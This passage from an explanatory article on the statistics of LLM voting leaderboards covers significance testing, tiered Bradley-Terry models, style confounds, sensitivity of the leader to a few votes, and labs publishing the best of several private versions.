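The first row is uncertain because one pair is almost exactly at the threshold. In the last row, Carbon and Argon could each fall to fourth, and every other model in the top ten could rise to fourth or higher, so all ten are tied under Arena's definition.

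Holm's method is the best default for finding separated pairs in a small group like this one. It separates Carbon and Argon from each of the six Claude models, 12 pairs in all. It does not separate Carbon from Argon, whose 7-point gap has a p-value of 0.22. Even a clear difference may be too small to matter to a user. For example, with its 19-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7, Argon would win about 53% of their battles.

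A developer who decides beforehand to compare one new model with one rival doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, but someone who searches the leaderboard for a large gap needs to correct for all the pairs they could have picked.

### Models that allow exact ties

Pairwise tests don't always divide models into clear groups. After the Holm correction, the tests don't separate Neon and Muse Wonder from the two models above them or the six below, but they do separate the two above from the six below. "Not significantly different" can't mean "equal" here, because two models that were both equal to Neon would also be equal to each other.

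Xinran Li, Maoran Xu and Guanyu Hu avoid this inconsistency in *When Do Sports Leagues Stop Being Competitive?* with a model that sorts teams into tiers and gives all teams in a tier the same strength. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit almost always gives every competitor a different strength, so it produces a strict order even when the data can't support one.

The model draws provisional strengths from a normal distribution and limits the sum of the strength gaps between all pairs of teams to $r$. If the sum exceeds $r$, the model moves the strengths to the closest set that satisfies the limit. The permitted sets form a solid with flat faces, edges and corners. The closest point can lie on an edge or at a corner where some gaps are exactly zero, so ties in strength have a nonzero probability. The match results then determine which ties are plausible.

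Li, Xu and Hu tested the method on simulated seasons with 20 teams and 380 matches. They used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the estimated tiers matched the true ones. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random grouping. Its average was between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the setting.

The model was then applied to 25 Premier League seasons, from 1995–96 to 2019–20. It found ten tiers in 2006–07 but only six in the more balanced 2010–11 season. Arsenal and Liverpool both finished 2006–07 with 68 points, but the model put Arsenal in a higher tier. Arsenal had beaten the champions, Manchester United, twice, while Liverpool had lost to them twice.

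The 2011–12 season is another example of why a measure of the whole league is a poor guide to the gap between its leaders. Manchester City and Manchester United finished level on 89 points, 19 ahead of the third team, but the model assigned that season to the more unequal of its two eras.

Li, Xu and Hu mention language-model preference data as another possible use. Tiers would be easier to read than 427 overlapping rank spreads, and each model would belong to only one tier. But a shared tier doesn't prove that models are equal. The tiers depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions and the amount of data, and more votes could split a tier. The method also has to solve an optimisation problem each time it evaluates a set of strengths, which Li, Xu and Hu expect to require a lot of computation when there are many competitors.

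### How many battles a separation takes

Li, Xu and Hu also prove how the number of matches needed to detect a difference grows as the difference shrinks. They consider one competitor that plays $m$ matches and test whether its wins are too far from $m/2$ to be luck. If its chance of winning is $0.5 + \delta$ and $\delta$ is small, the number needed is approximately

$$m \approx \frac{d^2}{4\delta^2},$$

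where $d$ is about 2.8 for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. This is the same inverse-square rule as in the earlier formula for direct battles between two models.

They state the result in terms of the limit $r$ on the sum of all gaps. For $N$ competitors who all play each other equally often,

$$m \approx \frac{4(N-1)^2 d^2}{r^2}.$$

This number of matches applies to the easiest case, in which one competitor differs from the rest and all the others are tied. If the same total gap is spread over many competitors, a typical one is closer to average and needs more matches to be distinguished from it. A single very weak model is therefore much easier to detect than small differences among the leaders.

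By this rule, detecting a 10-point advantage over a field of equal rivals takes 9,500 decisive battles, the same as in a direct comparison, and detecting a 5-point advantage takes about 38,000. Carbon has 4,255 votes, so its advantage would have to be about 15 points to be detected, or more if some of those votes were ties. Separating Carbon from Argon is harder because both ratings are uncertain. If the true gap is 7 points, both models would need about five times as many votes for an 80% chance of detecting it.

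As with the ratio, repeated checking causes false alarms. Li, Xu and Hu point out that if we repeat the test after every battle with the same threshold, we will eventually reject equality even when it is true. The random excess of wins occasionally grows faster than $\sqrt{m}$, so with enough battles it will cross any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{m}$. A threshold that grows like $\sqrt{m \log\log m}$ can prevent this, but detecting a real difference then takes somewhat more battles.

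## What can spread win rates apart besides better answers

A significant ratio means that the votes are not coin flips between equal models, but it does not mean that the higher-ranked models give better answers or that their order will last. Formatting can win votes, and a few votes can decide first place. Results between closely related models don't fit the assumption that each model has a single strength. Labs can also test several versions of a model and publish only the one with the luckiest score. Each of these problems needs its own check.

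### Formatting, length and vocabulary

Compar:IA is an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes from its French conversations. For each battle they reconstructed the text on the screen when the user voted, and measured its formatting, length and language. They then added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

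$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f.$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the difference, measured in standard deviations, in feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning, and the $\beta$s are the strengths after allowing for style.

One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning (about 18 rating points). The same increase in length went with 8% higher odds (about 14 points), and in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds (about 27 points). Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

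These associations may arise because formatting sways voters whatever the content, in which case adjusting for it removes a bias. They may also arise because stronger models structure their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes part of what makes those models better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 after adjusting for formatting. The adjusted ranking also had the lower correlation with the six other benchmarks they could use, but none of the differences was statistically clear. They recommend publishing both rankings and say that determining which explanation is right would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

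The same approach can adjust the ratio for style. Using only decisive votes, an analyst can fit a model with style effects but equal strengths, then fit it again with a separate strength for each model. If the models are equal apart from style, twice the gain in log-likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. Dividing this doubled gain by $N-1$ and taking the square root gives the style-adjusted ratio. Leaving the style terms out of both fits gives the unadjusted ratio.

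The ratings from *RSI Arena*, the study in which ten AI agents each trained a language model, allow a rough version of this comparison. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Style control, which adjusted for length, headers, lists and bold text, reduced the standard deviation of the eleven first-round ratings from 105 points to 62. It also reduced the version of the ratio for published ratings, $\sqrt{Q/(k-1)}$, from about 3.3 to 2.1. Both ratios use the margins of the adjusted ratings, because the study doesn't publish margins for the unadjusted ones. The 5% critical value for eleven models is 1.35, so the models still differ after the adjustment, but by much less. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained one by 21 points before the adjustment and was level with it afterwards.

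The second round shows how hard it is to separate style from quality. In the first round, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave very short answers, with a median of 61 tokens (words or parts of words). After three more days of training, with first-round votes as feedback, its median rose to 508 tokens, and its gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Longer answers alone could not have produced that gain if style control had fully removed the effect of length, so either the new answers were better or style control missed part of what voters liked about them.

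A large drop in the ratio after style control therefore shows that much of the spread is associated with style, but not that voters were wrong to care about style. If the ratio stays high, that doesn't prove the leaders give better answers, because style control covers only the features someone has measured. Compar:IA's results for vocabulary illustrate this limit, since the usual controls for length and formatting leave vocabulary out.

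### Votes between related models

Bakshi and colleagues, who found that votes between closely related models are more decisive than Bradley-Terry predicts, added a multiplier $k$ to the model for each kind of relationship:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j).$$

Unrelated models have $k = 1$. The estimated $k$ is 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. This is probably because similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

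This doesn't cause false alarms in a test of equal strength. If two models have the same strength, $s_i - s_j$ is zero and each has an even chance of winning, whatever the multiplier. The multiplier matters when models differ in strength, because the ratio then depends on whether they are matched against related or unrelated models.

Suppose ten versions of one model have a true spread of 0.02 when the gaps between them are measured through unrelated opponents. If they battle only each other, a multiplier of 1.37 raises the spread to about 0.027. With 2,500 battles per model, this raises the typical ratio from 2.2 to 2.9. An arena for one developer's test versions can therefore have a higher ratio than a general arena with the same gaps in strength. The effect is small on Arena, because about 89% of the votes in the main data set were between unrelated models. Correcting for relatedness changed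 no rating by more than 8 points.

The multiplier also depends on how the analyst treats ties. Versions of one model tied in 44% of their battles, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The 1.37 figure comes from decisive votes alone and drops to 1.19 if ties count as half-wins.

The same study also found that the results of individual pairs varied more around the Bradley-Terry predictions than they would if votes were independent. The variance was 1.71 times the expected amount in the main data set and 1.13 times in a newer one with a thirteenth of the votes. This could happen because votes depend on each other or because one strength per model can't describe every matchup. If equal models showed the same excess as in the main data set, it would inflate the score statistic $S$ by a factor of 1.71 and the ratio by 1.31. Correcting for this would lower a ratio of 1.5 among twenty models to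 1.15, below the critical value of 1.26. An analyst can estimate the excess variance factor from the arena's votes and divide $S$ by it, as Bakshi and colleagues did with their own test statistics.

The best way for a developer to check whether a new version beats the old one is to compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents were off by about 2.5 points no matter how many votes were collected, because more votes don't reduce the bias.

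### How a few votes can decide first place

The ratio describes the whole leaderboard, but first place depends only on the gap between the top two models. Suppose ten models fight 100 decisive battles per pair. The leader wins 550 of its 900 battles, the runner-up 549, and the others about 425 each. The ratio is 3.3, far above the critical value of 1.37. If one of the leader's wins over the runner-up had gone the other way, the two would have swapped places without changing the ratio.

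Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the leader in a Chatbot Arena data set by removing 2 of its 57,477 votes (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

Surprising losses like these have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry fit. Dropping vote $n$ changes the fitted strengths by approximately

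$$-H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n - p_n),$$

where $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is its predicted chance of winning. The list $x_n$ has 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest, and $H$ is the information matrix. If a model had a 95% chance and lost, $y_n - p_n$ is −0.95. If it won as expected, the value is only 0.05.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended this method from dropping votes to adding and reversing them. Their program estimates how much each possible change would affect the gap between two models and selects the most influential changes, up to 5% of the data. It then refits the ratings to confirm that the order has changed. The table shows how many changes it took to replace the leader in five of their seven data sets.

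| Data set | Votes or matches | Dropped | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| Tennis, top ten players | 278 | 6 | 3 |

Huang, Shen and colleagues needed to drop only 18 votes on WebDev Arena and 28 on Vision Arena. These counts are better read as upper limits, because the search is approximate.

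Margins of error give some protection, but not much. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower model has to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlap. That took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 dropped votes instead of 2. Removing a whole model can change the rankings more. When they deleted the most influential model and its battles, which made up about 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed places, some by as many as ten ranks.

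A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a tiny share of the votes. In the ten-model example, a lead of about 44 wins would be significant at the 5% level for two models chosen in advance. Reversing 22 of the leader's wins over the runner-up, or 0.5% of all votes, would erase it. Random variation grows with the square root of the number of votes, so with a hundred times as many votes, a lead would have to be about 440 wins to be significant. Reversing 220 votes, or 0.05% of the total, would erase that lead. Very small percentages are therefore normal on large arenas, and the number of votes that must be reversed is more informative.

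Removing the most damaging votes is also a much harsher test than removing votes at random. When Huang, Shen and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In their eight other data sets, the leader stayed first in every trial. Random removal measures sampling luck, much as a confidence interval does. The targeted search matters if a few votes could be wrong for a shared reason, such as coming from one careless or dishonest person. One person could easily cast 22 votes, since the most active users on Chatbot Arena cast more than 50 each.

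It is therefore useful to report, next to the ratio, how many votes it takes to change the leader or the top ten. Anyone with the vote data can then read the battles behind those votes. There is good reason to remove any that are spam or obvious mistakes, but removing them only because they are influential would bias the ranking.

### Publishing the best of several versions

Labs can also affect the spread by choosing which models appear on the leaderboard. In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few favoured companies test many unreleased versions and publish only the best score. Its researchers collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private tests, for example three versions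 at a time per company.

Arena replied that any company could test as many versions as the platform had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's researchers worked, test nine unreleased models in 2025. The preliminary label was to stay on a model's score until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel.

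*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena also disagreed about how much a lab gains from testing several versions of a model. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in its summary, but at about 50 points for twenty in its main text. Both figures come from simulations. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the variance in those simulations arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

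The gain from picking the highest-scoring version depends on how much the versions' scores vary. The best of 50 equally good versions typically scores 2.25 standard errors above their true rating. With 3,000 votes per version, 36% of them without a winner, the standard error is about 5 points, so luck alone produces a gain of about 11 points, the same as Arena's estimate. For picking the best of twenty versions to produce a 50-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is possible only if the versions really differ or have far fewer votes.

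*The Leaderboard Illusion* provides the only direct evidence of differences between versions of the same model. It reports a test of two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Given the scores' margins of error, the 38-point gap has a p-value of about 0.03, so the versions probably did differ, but one pair can't show how much versions usually vary.

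Suppose a lab tests ten versions with 2,000 decisive votes each, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will typically be 19.5 points above the average version's true rating. About 12 of those points are a real advantage and about 7 are luck. Arena is right that new votes remove the lucky part and that finding the best version is a legitimate use of testing. But a rival that can test only one version doesn't get the 12 points, and new votes won't change that. Even Arena's 11 points are more than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026.

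The effect on the ratio depends on how many labs test several versions of a model and publish the best score. Suppose twenty labs have equally good models, and some of them do this with ten equally good versions each. Every version gets the same number of votes, and the published score includes the votes from testing.

| Labs that publish the best of ten | Typical ratio | Chance that one of them ranks first |
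|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.00 | – |
| One | 1.04 | 34% |
| Ten | 1.14 | 91% |
| All twenty | 0.59 | 100% |

If one of twenty labs with equal models publishes only the best of ten scores, the ratio barely changes, but that lab's chance of first place rises from 5% to 34%, because it has 10 of the 29 scores. If half the labs do this, the spread widens, and the test will find differences between equal models more than 5% of the time. If all of them do it, the published scores are all high by luck and lie close together. The ratio then typically falls below 0.73, the 5th percentile for twenty equal models without selection, and the test could miss real differences.

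A lucky gain shrinks as new votes reduce the test votes' share of the total. A gain of 12 points from 2,000 test votes falls to 6 after another 2,000 votes and to about 1 after another 18,000. The safest check is again to use only later votes, here those cast after each model's release.
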